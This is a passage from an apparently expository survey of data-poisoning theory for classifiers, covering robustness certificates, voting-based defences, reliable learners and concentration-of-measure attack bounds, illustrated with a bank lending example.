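The required size depends on the projection number of H. Any finite list of classifiers from H, with repeats allowed, has a set of points where fewer than 1/ℓ of the classifiers disagree with the majority. The projection number k_p is the smallest ℓ ≥ 2 such that, for every list, some single member of H agrees with the majority on all of these points. If no such ℓ exists, the projection number is infinite and the method does not apply.

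The class of intervals, including the empty interval, has projection number 3. The intervals [0, 2], [1, 5] and [4, 6] show that 2 is not enough, because their majority vote labels the points 1.5, 3 and 4.5 as 1, 0 and 1, which no single interval can do. To see that 3 is enough, take any three points a < b < c at each of which fewer than a third of the intervals disagree with the majority. At least one interval then agrees with the majority at all three points, so the majority labels cannot be 1, 0 and 1. A single interval can therefore reproduce the vote on all points with such large majorities.

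For halfspaces, the projection number equals the VC dimension d, which is one more than the number of features. The proper algorithm resembles Stable Partition and Vote, with a stricter requirement on the vote:

1. Cut the sample into ⌊5k_pηn⌋ parts of about 1/(5k_pη) examples, and train a proper learner on each.
2. Return a member of H that agrees with the majority at every point where fewer than 1/(2k_p) of the models dissent.

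The attacker changes at most 1/(4k_p) of the parts. By Markov's inequality, the share of wrong votes on clean data is also below 1/(4k_p), except with probability at most 4k_p times the clean risk of one model. When the share is that small, fewer than 1/(2k_p) of the models are wrong after the attack, so the majority is right and the returned classifier agrees with it.

For halfspaces, Hanneke and colleagues use the support vector machine as the base learner, which is proper and has an expected clean error of at most d/(m+1) on m examples. Each model therefore has an error of at most 5ηd², and the adversarial risk is at most 4d × 5ηd² = 20ηd³. This bound has two more factors of d than the bound for the ordinary vote, one because the parts are smaller and the other because far fewer wrong votes can be tolerated.

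The constant is again loose, since the same argument gives 4ηd³ for d ≥ 2 with ⌊2dηn⌋ parts and a classifier that matches the majority vote wherever fewer than 1/d of the models predict the other label. A support vector machine trained on a single random subsample is also proper, and its bound of about 2√(dη) grows much more slowly with d, but it requires private randomness. The table compares the three learners for halfspaces, using the smaller constants.

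| Learner | Proper? | Needs private randomness? | Bound | d = 3, η = 1/700 | d = 11, η = 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition and vote | no | no | 16ηd | 6.9% | 1.8% |
| Vote replaced by one halfspace | yes | no | 4ηd³ | 15.4% | 53.2% |
| One random subsample | yes | yes | 2√(dη) | 13.1% | 6.6% |

The two proper learners have similar guarantees with two features. With ten, the deterministic learner's guarantee is worse than random guessing, but the ordinary vote still has a strong guarantee.

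Nobody has shown that a deterministic proper learner must do this badly. The only known lower bound for proper learners of halfspaces is the general one of order ηd, so the true dependence on d could lie anywhere from d to d³. For some classes, such as the income cutoff, empirical risk minimisation is proper and leaves only about a 4η fraction of applicants open to attack. Under untargeted noise, requiring deterministic learners to be proper does not increase their optimal error, because empirical risk minimisation achieves it. For randomised learners, however, Blanc proved that no random mixture of members of H can always achieve the optimal error, even when d = 1. Blanc's learner for nasty noise instead mixes majority votes, each among at most seven members of H.

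## Guarantees for a single prediction

The bank cannot tell from a bound on the adversarial risk which applicants are open to attack, so some learners also output a number k with each prediction. In a stability certificate, k means that no change to k training examples would alter the prediction. In a correctness guarantee, it means that the prediction is right unless the attacker changed more than k examples. Stability depends only on how the learner's predictions change with the data, whereas a correctness guarantee also requires an assumption about the true classifier.

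### The optimal certificate

Hanneke and colleagues define the optimal certificate of a learner A at a point x. Apart from a division by n, it is the largest k for which

A(S′)(x) = A(S)(x) for every S′ with d_H(S, S′) ≤ k.

Here S is the file the bank trained on, which may already contain the attacker's edits. The certificate is still useful because Hamming distance is symmetric. If the attacker made at most k edits, the clean file is one of the samples S′ in the definition, so the bank would have made the same prediction without the attack.

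The ball is usually too large to search for this k. Finding the minimum number of label flips that would change a linear classifier's prediction is NP-complete, so *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning* computes lower and upper bounds instead. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method for standard, unmodified training that is both sound (it never certifies a prediction that an attacker could change) and complete (it certifies every other prediction). Mixed-integer programs, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers, can take exponential time to solve.

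### Counting votes

Partition and vote allows a much cheaper calculation. Suppose that 55 of the bank's 70 models predict "defaulted" for an applicant and 15 predict "repaid". Each edit changes at most one vote, which reduces the lead of 40 by two. After 19 edits, the vote is at worst 36 to 34. The 20th edit can produce a 35–35 tie. Hanneke and colleagues' certificate is therefore

(votes for the prediction − votes against it)/2 − 1 = 40/2 − 1 = 19.

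The formula counts a tie as a changed prediction. The algorithm outputs label 1 on a tie, so the tie at the 20th edit would change a prediction of 0 but not a prediction of 1. With an odd number of models, the formula gives a half-integer. For a vote of 55 to 16 it gives 18.5, but the attacker needs 20 edits to reverse the majority, so the bank can safely round up to 19. The optimal certificate may be larger still, because an edit to a part does not always change its model's vote.

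Levine and Feizi derive a similar certificate for any number of classes. If N_c models vote for the winning class c, the certificate is

⌊(N_c − max over c′ ≠ c of (N_c′ + 1[c′ < c])) / 2⌋,

where 1[c′ < c] is 1 if c′ comes before c in the list of classes and 0 otherwise. The extra vote is there because their learner settles ties in favour of the earlier class. For 55 votes to 15, the result is 20 if the winner comes first and 19 if it comes second. But these numbers count insertions and deletions separately, so the certificates cover only ten and nine replacements. The bank's consecutive blocks allow 19, provided that the attacker cannot reorder the file.

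The risk bound for partition and vote also gives a lower bound on how often the certificate covers the full budget. Except with probability at most the risk bound, fewer than a third of the t models are wrong after any attack within budget, so the lead is more than t/3 votes. Half the lead is then more than t/6, which is at least ηn, so the certificate covers the full budget. For the bank with 70 parts and a budget of ten edits, this happens for at least 82% of applicants. For other applicants, an attacker may be able to remove the guarantee without changing the decision. Ten edits can turn a 55–15 vote into 45–25, which reduces the certificate from 19 to 9, below the budget.

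### Certified correctness

Gao and colleagues combine accuracy and stability in b-certified correctness, the probability, over a random test example, that a learner's prediction is right and has a certificate of at least b. With optimal certificates, its average over clean samples equals 1 minus the adversarial risk, because an attacker with b edits fails exactly when the prediction is right and those edits cannot change it. With smaller certificates, the average is a lower bound on 1 minus the adversarial risk.

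Gao and colleagues' voting learner, designed for budgets that are a vanishing fraction of n, also meets this stricter standard. Its certified correctness is at least 1 − ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample and the learner's random bits. Their random-subsample defence does not provide certificates.

A wrong prediction can also have a large certificate. Balcan and colleagues give the example of a learner that always outputs "negative", which has unlimited certificates even for its errors. In a vote, if 62 of the bank's 70 models reject an applicant who would repay, perhaps because similar borrowers are too rare to appear in most parts, the wrong decision has a certificate of 26. Agreement among the models makes the decision harder to change, but the models that agree may share the same error.

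Gao and colleagues require a certificate to hold even when the prediction is wrong. They considered a weaker rule under which it must hold only when the prediction is right. Under that rule, a learner known to resist b edits on most test points could certify every prediction against b edits, and certification would guarantee nothing beyond robustness.

### Certified accuracy on image data

Experiments usually measure certified accuracy, the share of test images that a model classifies correctly with a certificate of at least a given size. The attacker may use a different attack for each image, with the full budget each time, as in the five-step game.

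An early method came from *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020). In effect, the learner flips each training label with a fixed probability q below one half, trains a model, and predicts the label that such models give most often. Changing one real label raises the probability of any given list of noisy labels by a factor of at most (1 − q)/q. With two classes, if a model trained this way gives the less common answer with probability p, then k flipped labels cannot reverse the prediction as long as

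p × ((1 − q)/q)^k < 1/2.

For example, with q = 0.4 and p = 0.1%, the prediction withstands 15 flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues used linear classifiers, for which they could calculate the majority answer without training thousands of models.

Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation also covers inserted and deleted images. They designed a variant for attackers who can only flip labels. In this variant, every model first learns from all the images without their labels, then uses only the labels in its own part. The table shows the largest number of changes their methods could certify for at least half of the test images. GTSRB is a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes.

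| Data | Training images | Attack | Parts | Clean accuracy | Changes certified for half the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | insert or delete | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | insert or delete | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| GTSRB | 39,209 | insert or delete | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | flip labels | 3,000 | 93.9% | 645 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | flip labels | 1,000 | 89.0% | 392 |
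| GTSRB | 39,209 | flip labels | 400 | 95.8% | 176 |

Smoothing had reached 175 flips on CIFAR-10 and fewer than 200 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the results for the two kinds of attack differ greatly because the individual models differ in accuracy. A model with only 50 labels reaches 75.8% accuracy when the images are trustworthy, while a model that sees only 50 images reaches 23.2%. Without trustworthy images, the certificate allows nine changes, or 0.018% of the training set.

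These certificates are deterministic, whereas methods that train on random subsets have a small chance of producing a false certificate. On CIFAR-10 with ten inserted images, *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* reports certified accuracy below 40% for the randomized methods, with a 0.1% error rate, compared with more than 46% for Deep Partition Aggregation. False certificates also accumulate as a deployed system makes more predictions.

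*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* points out that certificates from a vote can also protect against backdoor attacks, because they apply to any image, including one with the attacker's pattern. This holds only if the pattern would not have fooled the learner without poisoned training data.

### Better use of the votes

Finite Aggregation obtains larger certificates by training several models on each part of the data. It splits the data into kd small parts and uses each part to train d of its kd models, so every model still trains on about 1/k of the data. One poisoned image now affects d models, but these do not all vote for the winning class. Suppose 16 models use one part, of which ten vote for the winner, four for the runner-up and two for other classes. If all 16 switch to the runner-up, the lead shrinks by 10 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 22 votes. The equivalent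 figure for Deep Partition Aggregation is 16 × 2 = 32, because its certificate assumes that every affected model voted for the winner. In experiments, Finite Aggregation raised certified accuracy by up to 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on GTSRB. Training takes d times as much computation.

*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead changes how the votes are counted. In a plain vote, a vote for a class outside the top two adds nothing to the winner's lead over the runner-up. The method therefore adds a second round, in which every model votes for whichever of the top two classes it scores higher.

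Suppose 70 models each train on a separate part, and that 30 vote for cat, 24 for dog, 10 for bird and 6 for other classes. In a plain vote, three changes can bring cat and dog level. If 13 of the 16 remaining models prefer cat to dog, cat wins the run-off by 43 to 27. The attacker then has three options:

- **Make dog win the run-off.** Eight changes produce a tie at 35.
- **Eliminate cat in the first round.** Dog and bird must both catch up with cat, which takes ten changes.
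- **Get bird into the run-off in place of dog, and make it win.** Bird needs seven changes to catch dog in the first round. If cat would beat bird by 48 to 22 in a run-off, the second step takes 13 changes, some of which can serve both purposes.

The cheapest option takes eight changes, so the prediction withstands seven, compared with two in a plain vote.

Rezaei and colleagues also tested a boosted form of Deep Partition Aggregation, which trains d models with different random seeds on each part and averages their scores. The table shows certified accuracy, with d = 16 for MNIST and d = 32 for the other datasets.

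| Data and k | Changes | Finite Aggregation | Finite Aggregation with run-off | Boosted partition with run-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1,200 | 100 | 92.8% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| MNIST, 1,200 | 500 | 32.0% | 36.8% | 44.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 5 | 61.3% | 62.6% | 66.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 20 | 19.9% | 22.0% | 47.6% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 5 | 83.5% | 83.6% | 83.7% |
| GTSRB, 50 | 20 | 49.7% | 51.8% | 58.4% |

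The run-off helps most against large attacks. However, the 47.6% on CIFAR-10 is hard to explain, because the same method reached only 27.5% with d = 16, and doubling d changed its results by less than one point in the other settings compared.

More recent work certifies other kinds of training. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the parameters that a single model could reach under any allowed poisoning, so it needs no vote. In one experiment, a classifier of retinal scans learned to recognise an additional condition from batches of 6,000 images. The certified accuracy fell to the model's original accuracy only when the attacker could mislabel at least 600 images per batch, or 20% of those showing the new condition. When the attacker could alter images rather than labels, the same drop required about 500 images, with changes slightly above 0.02 to each pixel value. These figures cannot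 be compared directly with those for CIFAR-10, because the model had already been trained on clean data and the task had only two classes.

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) certifies models that combine images with language and learn a new task from a few labelled examples. Every test input has its own small training set, and the attacker's budget applies to that set.

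### The lethal dose conjecture

Better voting rules can help only up to a point, because an attacker who can change enough examples can defeat any learner. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proposes a limit for each test point x. Let m be the smallest number of clean examples from which some learner predicts the most likely label of x with probability at least τ, a fixed constant. The conjecture is that, for any learner trained on n examples, some attack can reduce the probability of this prediction to that of a random guess by changing only on the order of n/m examples on average. It excludes learners that ignore the data, since one of them might always give the right answer by luck.

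Let U and V be two possible distributions under which x has different labels. Let δ be their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event.

1. **Clean data.** With m examples, the probability of any given answer differs by at most mδ between U and V. A learner therefore needs at least about 1/δ examples to tell them apart reliably.
2. **Poisoned data.** An attacker can make a sample from U look exactly like a sample from V by changing δn examples on average. The learner then cannot know which label is right.

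In the bank's case with d equally common occupations, U and V could differ only in the outcome for one occupation, so δ = 1/d. The bank needs on the order of d records to learn that outcome, and the attacker needs about n/d edits to hide it. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* proves matching rates for this kind of task, where the learner must memorise labels one by one. It also proves them for a task where the groups of inputs are already known and the learner only has to match k groups to k labels. For classes that follow Gaussian distributions, the paper proves lower bounds on the number of clean examples the learner needs and upper bounds on the number of edits the attacker needs.

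The two quantities no longer match when labels are noisy. Take a single point whose label is 1 with probability 1/2 + γ. A learner needs on the order of 1/γ² clean labels to find the more likely label, so the conjecture implies that an attacker could defeat every learner with about γ²n edits. But in a majority vote over n labels, the more likely label leads by about 2γn, and the attacker must change on the order of γn labels to remove that lead. With γ = 1% and a million labels, that is roughly 10,000 edits instead of 100. The ratio grows as γ shrinks, so no constant factor can account for the difference. The conjecture is therefore more plausible for tasks with reliable labels, such as classifying standard image collections.

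It is useful there because it suggests that the way to tolerate more poison is to learn from fewer examples. The same paper tested this with data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. On CIFAR-10 the models reached similar accuracy with half the data, so the learner could use twice as many parts. This roughly doubled the attack size it could certify, and on GTSRB the certified size more than tripled.

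The conjecture concerns targeted attacks. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) notes that it may overestimate what an untargeted attacker can do, because that attacker must use one poisoned sample against all test points, even if each point would require different edits.

### Guarantees that the prediction is correct

Balcan and colleagues wanted a learner that certifies the truth of its answers. Their robustly-reliable learner trains on a possibly poisoned sample S′ and gives each x a label y and a level η. The requirement is that y = h*(x) whenever

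- the true classifier h* belongs to H and makes no errors on the clean sample S, and
- S′ differs from S in at most a fraction η of the examples.

A negative η means the learner abstains. The requirement covers every S′ within the budget, so it holds even if the attacker aimed all the edits at x.

The assumption about h* makes such a guarantee possible. If the attacker changed at most b examples, h* makes at most b errors on S′. The learner cannot identify h*, but if all members of H with at most b errors on S′ give x the same label, that label must be correct. To find the largest such b, the learner computes e₀ and e₁, the fewest errors on S′ made by any member of H that labels x as 0 and 1, respectively. It predicts the label with the smaller number and guarantees that the prediction is correct if the attacker changed at most max(e₀, e₁) − 1 examples. If the two numbers are equal, it abstains.

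Suppose the best income cutoff that rejects an applicant makes 3 errors on the bank's file, and the best one that approves the applicant makes 15. If some cutoff fits the clean file perfectly, the rejection is correct unless the attacker changed at least 15 records, so the guarantee covers 14 edits. The usual stability argument for empirical risk minimisation covers only five, because each edit can reduce the difference of 12 by two. The correctness guarantee covers more edits because it considers only clean files that some cutoff fits perfectly, while stability must hold for every nearby file. If a perfect cutoff exists, at least three records must also be false, because every cutoff makes at least 3 errors. If the bank is sure that nobody changed more than two, then no cutoff fits the clean file perfectly.

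The learner needs two runs of empirical risk minimisation for each applicant, so it is practical only if each run is fast. It forces a label on x by adding n + 1 copies of x with that label to the file, so that any classifier that gives x a different label makes too many errors to be chosen.

### Points without a guarantee

Balcan and colleagues showed that a point can have a guarantee of level η under every attack within that budget exactly when h* agrees on that point with every member of H that differs from h* on at most a fraction 2η of the clean sample. The learner just described covers all such points. To see why no learner can cover any others, suppose h differs from h* on 2ηn examples and also on x. The attacker relabels half of those 2ηn examples to match h. The resulting sample is within ηn edits of one that h* fits perfectly and of one that h fits perfectly, so a guaranteed label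 for x would be wrong in one of the two cases.

For the income cutoff, the points without a guarantee are the same fraction of applicants, roughly 4η, that an attacker can target. The fraction can be much larger for other classes. In the earlier example of halfspaces on two circles, small tilts of the boundary can reach every point, so with a large sample no point could have a guarantee at a fixed η. The attacker can make the learner abstain but can't cause a confident error.

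The bank can estimate its coverage from the poisoned file alone. If all members of H with an error of at most 3η on S′ agree about x, then x has a guarantee of level η under every attack within budget on the unknown clean file, because any classifier within 2η of h* on the clean sample has an error of at most 3η on S′. Balcan and colleagues suggest using this check before deploying a system in a hostile environment.

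For linear separators through the origin and points spread uniformly over a ball in d dimensions, the share without a guarantee is at most

π√d (2η + ε),

where ε allows for the finite sample. With η = 1%, ε = 0.1% and d = 9, more than 80% of points have a guarantee. At the same η the bound becomes vacuous above about 230 dimensions.

Exact empirical risk minimisation is generally intractable for linear separators when the data contain errors. Balcan and colleagues therefore designed a polynomial-time method for malicious noise, where the attacker controls a random subset of the examples. It works for isotropic log-concave distributions, which include the standard Gaussian. The method first finds a separator with an error of order η, which implies that it is within a small angle of the true one. It then guarantees predictions only for points far enough from the boundary that no separator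 within this angle could label them differently. The share of points without a guarantee is of order √d η, up to logarithmic factors. Gao and colleagues had obtained a similar rate, but only for stability under a uniform distribution and without a polynomial-time algorithm.

If no classifier in H is perfect, the guarantee has to be weaker. Balcan and colleagues then guarantee only that a confident prediction agrees with every classifier in H whose error on the clean sample is below a chosen limit. Such a prediction can be wrong about x, but only if all of these classifiers are wrong too.

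### Flexible classes

The guarantee disappears when H is very flexible. If H contains two classifiers that fit the whole training set perfectly but disagree about x, the learner has to abstain. If H can fit any labels, this happens at every new point. *Regularized Robustly Reliable Learners and Instance Targeted Attacks* (Blum and Saless, 2024) replaces the assumption that h* belongs to a small class with the assumption that h* is simple.

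Their learner takes x and a budget b, and outputs a label y and two complexity levels, c_low and c_high. Some classifier of complexity c_low gives x the label y and makes at most b errors on the training set. Every classifier that has complexity below c_high and makes at most b errors also gives x the label y. So y is correct if the attacker added at most b examples and the complexity of h* is below c_high.

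For points on a line, one measure of a classifier's complexity is the number of times it switches between the two labels. In an example by Blum and Saless, the learner's answers for one test point change with the attacker's budget.

| Poisoned examples allowed | Label | Correct if the true classifier has |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | + | fewer than 9 switches |
| 3 | + | fewer than 4 switches |
| 5 | + | fewer than 2 switches |
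| 6 | either | no guarantee |
| 7 | − | no switches |

The user must therefore judge how much of the data might be poisoned and how complicated the true classifier might be. If that classifier has c switches that are not too close together, (b + 1)c/ε examples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to guarantee predictions for all but a fraction ε of the population. The learner can first build tables by working through the data from both ends. Each prediction then takes time proportional to b and needs no retraining.

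The attacker in this model can only add examples, and the fewest points have a guarantee when the attacker adds none. This is because the learner must already allow for every sufficiently simple classifier with at most b errors, and extra examples can only rule some of these out. An attacker who replaces examples is stronger because removing true examples can bring excluded classifiers back within the error limit, which is why Balcan and colleagues' condition has 2η instead of η.

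Another measure, which works for any classifier and any number of classes, treats a classifier as simple at x if its decision boundary is far from x. Suppose b = 2, the third-nearest borrower who repaid has an income $9,000 away from the applicant's, and the third-nearest who defaulted has an income $4,000 away. A classifier that predicts "repaid" and makes at most two errors must have a boundary within $4,000 of the applicant. The learner therefore predicts "defaulted", which is correct if the true boundary is more than $4,000 away and the file contains at most two poisoned records.

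Blum and Saless also consider the distance from the boundary to all the data, not just to x. With two classes, an efficient algorithm finds the best possible guarantees by matching nearby examples with opposite labels. They prove that the problem is NP-hard with three or more classes.

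## Amplifying rare errors, and the failure of deterministic learners on noisy labels

The lower bound of order ηd relies on a distribution that the attacker designs. Other attacks work on any distribution and any deterministic learner, as long as the learner sometimes gets the test point wrong on clean data. By changing on the order of √n examples, the attacker can make this occasional error almost certain.

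### Concentration of measure

These attacks use a property of independent random draws called concentration of measure, which Talagrand explored systematically in *Concentration of Measure and Isoperimetric Inequalities in Product Spaces* (1994). Roughly, if a set of possible outcomes has probability at least one half, then most other outcomes are close to it. In Hamming distance, this is true of much smaller sets too. Let F be any set of samples of size n, and let ε be the probability that a clean sample belongs to F. A clean sample then lies within b edits of F with probability at least

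1 − e^(−b²/n)/ε.

If γ is the largest acceptable share of exceptions, then e^(−b²/n)/ε must be at most γ, which gives

b = √(n ln(1/(εγ))).

For example, suppose each list records 10,000 fair coin tosses, and F is the set of lists with at least 5,116 heads. F has a probability of about 1%. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so a typical list has about 5,000 heads and needs 116 edits to enter F. About 99% of lists have at least 4,884 heads and need at most 232 edits. With ε = γ = 0.01, the formula gives 304 edits, which is higher because the formula must hold for every set of probability 1%, under every distribution.

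The formula follows from McDiarmid's inequality. If a function depends on n independent draws and changing any one draw changes its value by at most 1, then the value falls t or more below its mean with probability at most e^(−2t²/n). The same bound holds for the probability that it rises t or more above its mean. Let f(S) be the number of edits needed to get from S into F. One edit to S changes f by at most 1.

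1. **The average distance.** Let a be the mean of f. On F itself f is zero, which is a below the mean, and this happens with probability ε. So ε ≤ e^(−2a²/n), and a is at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2).
2. **The spread.** The probability that f exceeds a by √(n ln(1/γ)/2) or more is at most γ.

Adding the two distances shows that all but a fraction γ of samples lie within

√(n/2) × (√ln(1/ε) + √ln(1/γ))

edits of F. This is never more than √(n ln(1/(εγ))), and the two are equal when ε = γ.

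### Raising the error at one test point

*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) applied concentration to poisoning. Fix a deterministic learner A and a test example (x, y), and let F be the set of samples S for which A(S)(x) ≠ y. The probability ε of F is the probability that A errs on x when trained on a clean sample. An attacker with a budget of b edits replaces the sample with a member of F if one is within b edits, and otherwise leaves it unchanged. With b = √(n ln(1/(εγ))), the learner errs on x with probability at least 1 − γ.

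The attacker can choose γ, the largest probability that the attack fails. Suppose a bank with 10,000 records would misjudge a certain applicant on 1% of the files it might have collected (ε = 0.01). To raise this to 99%, the attacker sets γ = 0.01. Then ln(1/(εγ)) = ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21, and the budget is √(10,000 × 9.21), which rounds up to 304 edits, or about 3% of the file. The table gives the budget for other values, also with 10,000 records.

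| Initial error ε | γ | Error after the attack, at least | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 50% | 231 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 99% | 304 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 372 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 99% | 372 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 0.01 | 99% | 712 |

The attacker's budget depends on ε and γ only through a logarithm, so near-certain success requires changing only slightly more records than a 50% chance does, and the attack works even when the initial error is tiny. The share of records the attacker must change falls as the dataset grows. With ε = γ = 0.01, it is 9.6% for a file of 1,000 records but only 0.3% for a file of one million.

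If the attacker's budget limits only the average number of edits, the attacker can succeed on every sample by moving to the nearest member of F. By the first step above, this takes at most √(n ln(1/ε)/2) edits on average, or about 152 for the bank.

The attacker does not need false labels. F has probability ε under the clean distribution, so if all labels under D are correct, F contains enough correctly labelled samples for the attack to work, and checking labels would not expose the attack. Unlike Blum and colleagues' clean-label attacker, which can only add examples, this one also removes true examples to make room for new ones.

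### Attacks that choose their examples, and attacks that run fast

In the earlier p-tampering attacks, chance decides which examples the attacker may change. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2017), in *Learning under p-Tampering Attacks*, proved that if a learner's error at x is ε, such an attacker can raise it to at least

ε/(1 − p(1 − ε))

in polynomial time, using correct labels only. With ε = 1% and p = 3%, this is just 1.03%, although about 300 of the bank's 10,000 records are open to tampering.

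An income cutoff shows why it matters whether an attacker can choose which examples to change. Suppose everyone below some true cutoff defaults, everyone above it repays, and the bank rejects applicants up to the highest income among recorded defaults. The bank wrongly approves an applicant below the true cutoff only if no record lies between the applicant's income and the cutoff. If this happens on 1% of files, a file contains 4.6 records in that gap on average. An attacker who can choose which records to replace needs at most ten edits to cause the error on 99% of files. Under p-tampering with p = 3%, the attacker has only a 3% chance of being able to change each of these records, and the error rate rises from 1% to about 1.15%.

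The same contrast exists for untargeted attacks with correct labels. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody showed that p-tampering cannot prevent PAC learning in the realizable setting for any p below 1. If the attacker can instead choose which examples to replace after seeing them, PAC learning is sometimes impossible.

Concentration proves that a harmful sample exists nearby, but does not provide a way to find it. Searching at random almost never works. In the coin example, flipping 300 randomly chosen tosses typically changes the number of heads by about 17, but a typical list needs 116 more heads. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's polynomial-time attack goes through the examples in order. At each step, the attacker estimates the probability that the learner will err on x, given the examples fixed so far, by completing the sample with fresh draws many times and running the learner on each version.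 The attacker replaces the current example if a replacement can raise this probability by about 1/√n, or if keeping the current example would lower it by that much.

This rule breaks down when the initial error is below about 1/√n, because the probability of an error can fall to zero before any change is large enough to trigger a replacement. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) solves this by using ratios. Its attacker replaces the current example if a replacement can multiply the probability of an error by at least e^λ, or if keeping the example would divide it by at least e^λ. With exact probabilities, this attacker always succeeds, because it replaces any example that would reduce the probability to zero.

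The number of edits follows from tracking the logarithm of the probability, which must rise by ln(1/ε) in total. Roughly, each edit gains at least λ, and each example left alone loses at most λ²/2 on average. This gives

λ × (expected number of edits) − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice of λ limits the expected number of edits to √(2n ln(1/ε)), which is about 304 for the bank and twice the bound on the average distance to F. In practice the attacker has to estimate the probabilities, and estimates of very small ones are unreliable, so the attacker gives up if the probability falls too low. Etesami and colleagues proved that this rarely happens. The final attack has a budget of order √(n ln(1/(εγ))) and runs in time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/γ. Limiting the attacker's computing time therefore gives little protection at any point where the initial error is large enough to matter.

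### The share of test points at risk

In these theorems, ε is the error at one test point across many possible training samples. Hanneke and colleagues note that such results do not show what fraction of test points is vulnerable. For example, two banks could both have a clean risk of 1%. The first misjudges the same 1% of applicants whatever training file it collects. The second judges everyone correctly on 99% of files and everyone wrongly on the other 1%. By the theorem, an attacker who can edit 304 of 10,000 records can raise the second bank's error to 99% for every applicant. The theorem adds nothing for the first bank, because the vulnerable applicants are already misjudged every time and the others have ε = 0.

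For the bank that rejects applicants up to the highest recorded default, the initial error is at least 1% only for applicants in a narrow band below the true cutoff, who make up 0.046% of the population. The theorem guarantees that 304 edits can raise the error for these applicants to 99%. A direct attack with the same budget can affect almost 3% of the population, because the attacker can replace every record between the applicant and the cutoff. The general formula can therefore greatly underestimate what an attacker can do to a particular learner.

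The theorem implies that a learner's prediction at a test point x can withstand edits to a fixed fraction of the training records only if the learner is correct at x on all but an exponentially small share of clean samples. If the prediction stays correct under any ηn edits for at least half of all samples, the initial error at x is at most 2e^(−η²n). With η = 1% and one million records, this bound is less than 10⁻⁴³.

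Partition and vote can meet this condition. The earlier bank has 7,000 records in 70 parts. Suppose each model misjudges a particular applicant with probability 3%. The models train on separate records, so they err independently, and the probability that at least 35 are wrong is about 2 × 10⁻³⁴. The formula gives a budget of 759 edits to raise this to 99%, far more than the ten the bank planned for. At a fixed η, the number of parts grows in proportion to n, so the initial error shrinks exponentially and the formula's budget becomes a fixed fraction of the sample instead of a multiple of √n.

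Concentration also applies to properties of the whole classifier. Suppose a learner's overall error exceeds 0.5% on one clean sample in 100. With 10,000 records per sample, Mahloujifar and colleagues' attack uses 304 edits to raise this to 99 samples in 100, without targeting a particular instance. This is consistent with the guarantee that empirical risk minimisation has an error of at most slightly above 2η when n is large, because the attack only pushes the error past a threshold that the learner already exceeds on some clean samples. The error may end up at only 0.6%.

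### The coin game

When a perfect classifier exists, a vote can make the initial error extremely small at most test points, but noisy labels can prevent this. Hanneke and colleagues showed this with the coin game, the five-step game played on a single point, like the earlier example of borrowers with identical files. The attacker picks the probability p that a coin gives 1, sees n training tosses and one test toss, and changes up to ηn of the training tosses. The learner then predicts the test toss.

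This game arises for any class with at least two classifiers, because two different classifiers disagree on some point x. The attacker can choose a distribution in which every example is x with a random label. The best classifier always predicts the more likely label, so OPT is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

Hanneke and colleagues proved that every deterministic learner fails badly at this game. For any η′ between 0 and 1/2, the attacker can choose p so that OPT is at most 1/2 − η′, yet the learner errs with probability at least 1 − 2/n. The budget needed is

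η′n + √(n ln n/2) + √(n ln(2n)),

and the last two terms are a vanishing share of n. The proof goes as follows.

1. **The output probability.** Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts 1 after training on n unaltered tosses of a coin with bias p. If the learner predicts 1 from a list of all 0s, the attacker picks p = 0 and wins every time without an edit, although OPT is zero. The same happens at p = 1 if the learner predicts 0 from a list of all 1s. In the remaining case, α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1.
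2. **A critical bias.** A list with k ones has probability p^k (1 − p)^(n−k). The function α is the sum of these terms over all lists from which the learner predicts 1, so it is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous. It rises from 0 to 1, so α(q) = 1/2 for some bias q. Assume that q is at most 1/2. If not, swap the two labels.
3. **The real coin.** The attacker picks p = q − η′, or p = 0 if this is negative. OPT is then p, which is at most 1/2 − η′.
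4. **The shift.** The attacker changes each training toss that shows 0 into a 1 with probability (q − p)/(1 − p). Each toss now shows 1 with probability p + (1 − p) × (q − p)/(1 − p) = q, independently of the others. The altered list looks exactly like n tosses of a coin with bias q. The shift takes at most η′n edits on average, and exceeds η′n + √(n ln n/2) with probability at most 1/n.
5. **The final push.** The learner predicts 0 from half of such lists and 1 from the other half, weighted by probability. Let F be the set of lists that lead to the wrong prediction for the actual test toss. F has probability 1/2, so by Talagrand's inequality all but a fraction 1/n of lists lie within √(n ln(2n)) edits of F. The attacker moves the list into F, and the learner errs.

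Each of the last two steps exceeds its share of the budget with probability at most 1/n, which accounts for the 2/n in the theorem.

The last step uses the amplification attack again, with an initial error of 1/2. A deterministic learner cannot avoid the attack by having a tiny initial error for every coin, because its output must change from 0 to 1 as the bias grows, and at some bias in between both predictions are equally likely.

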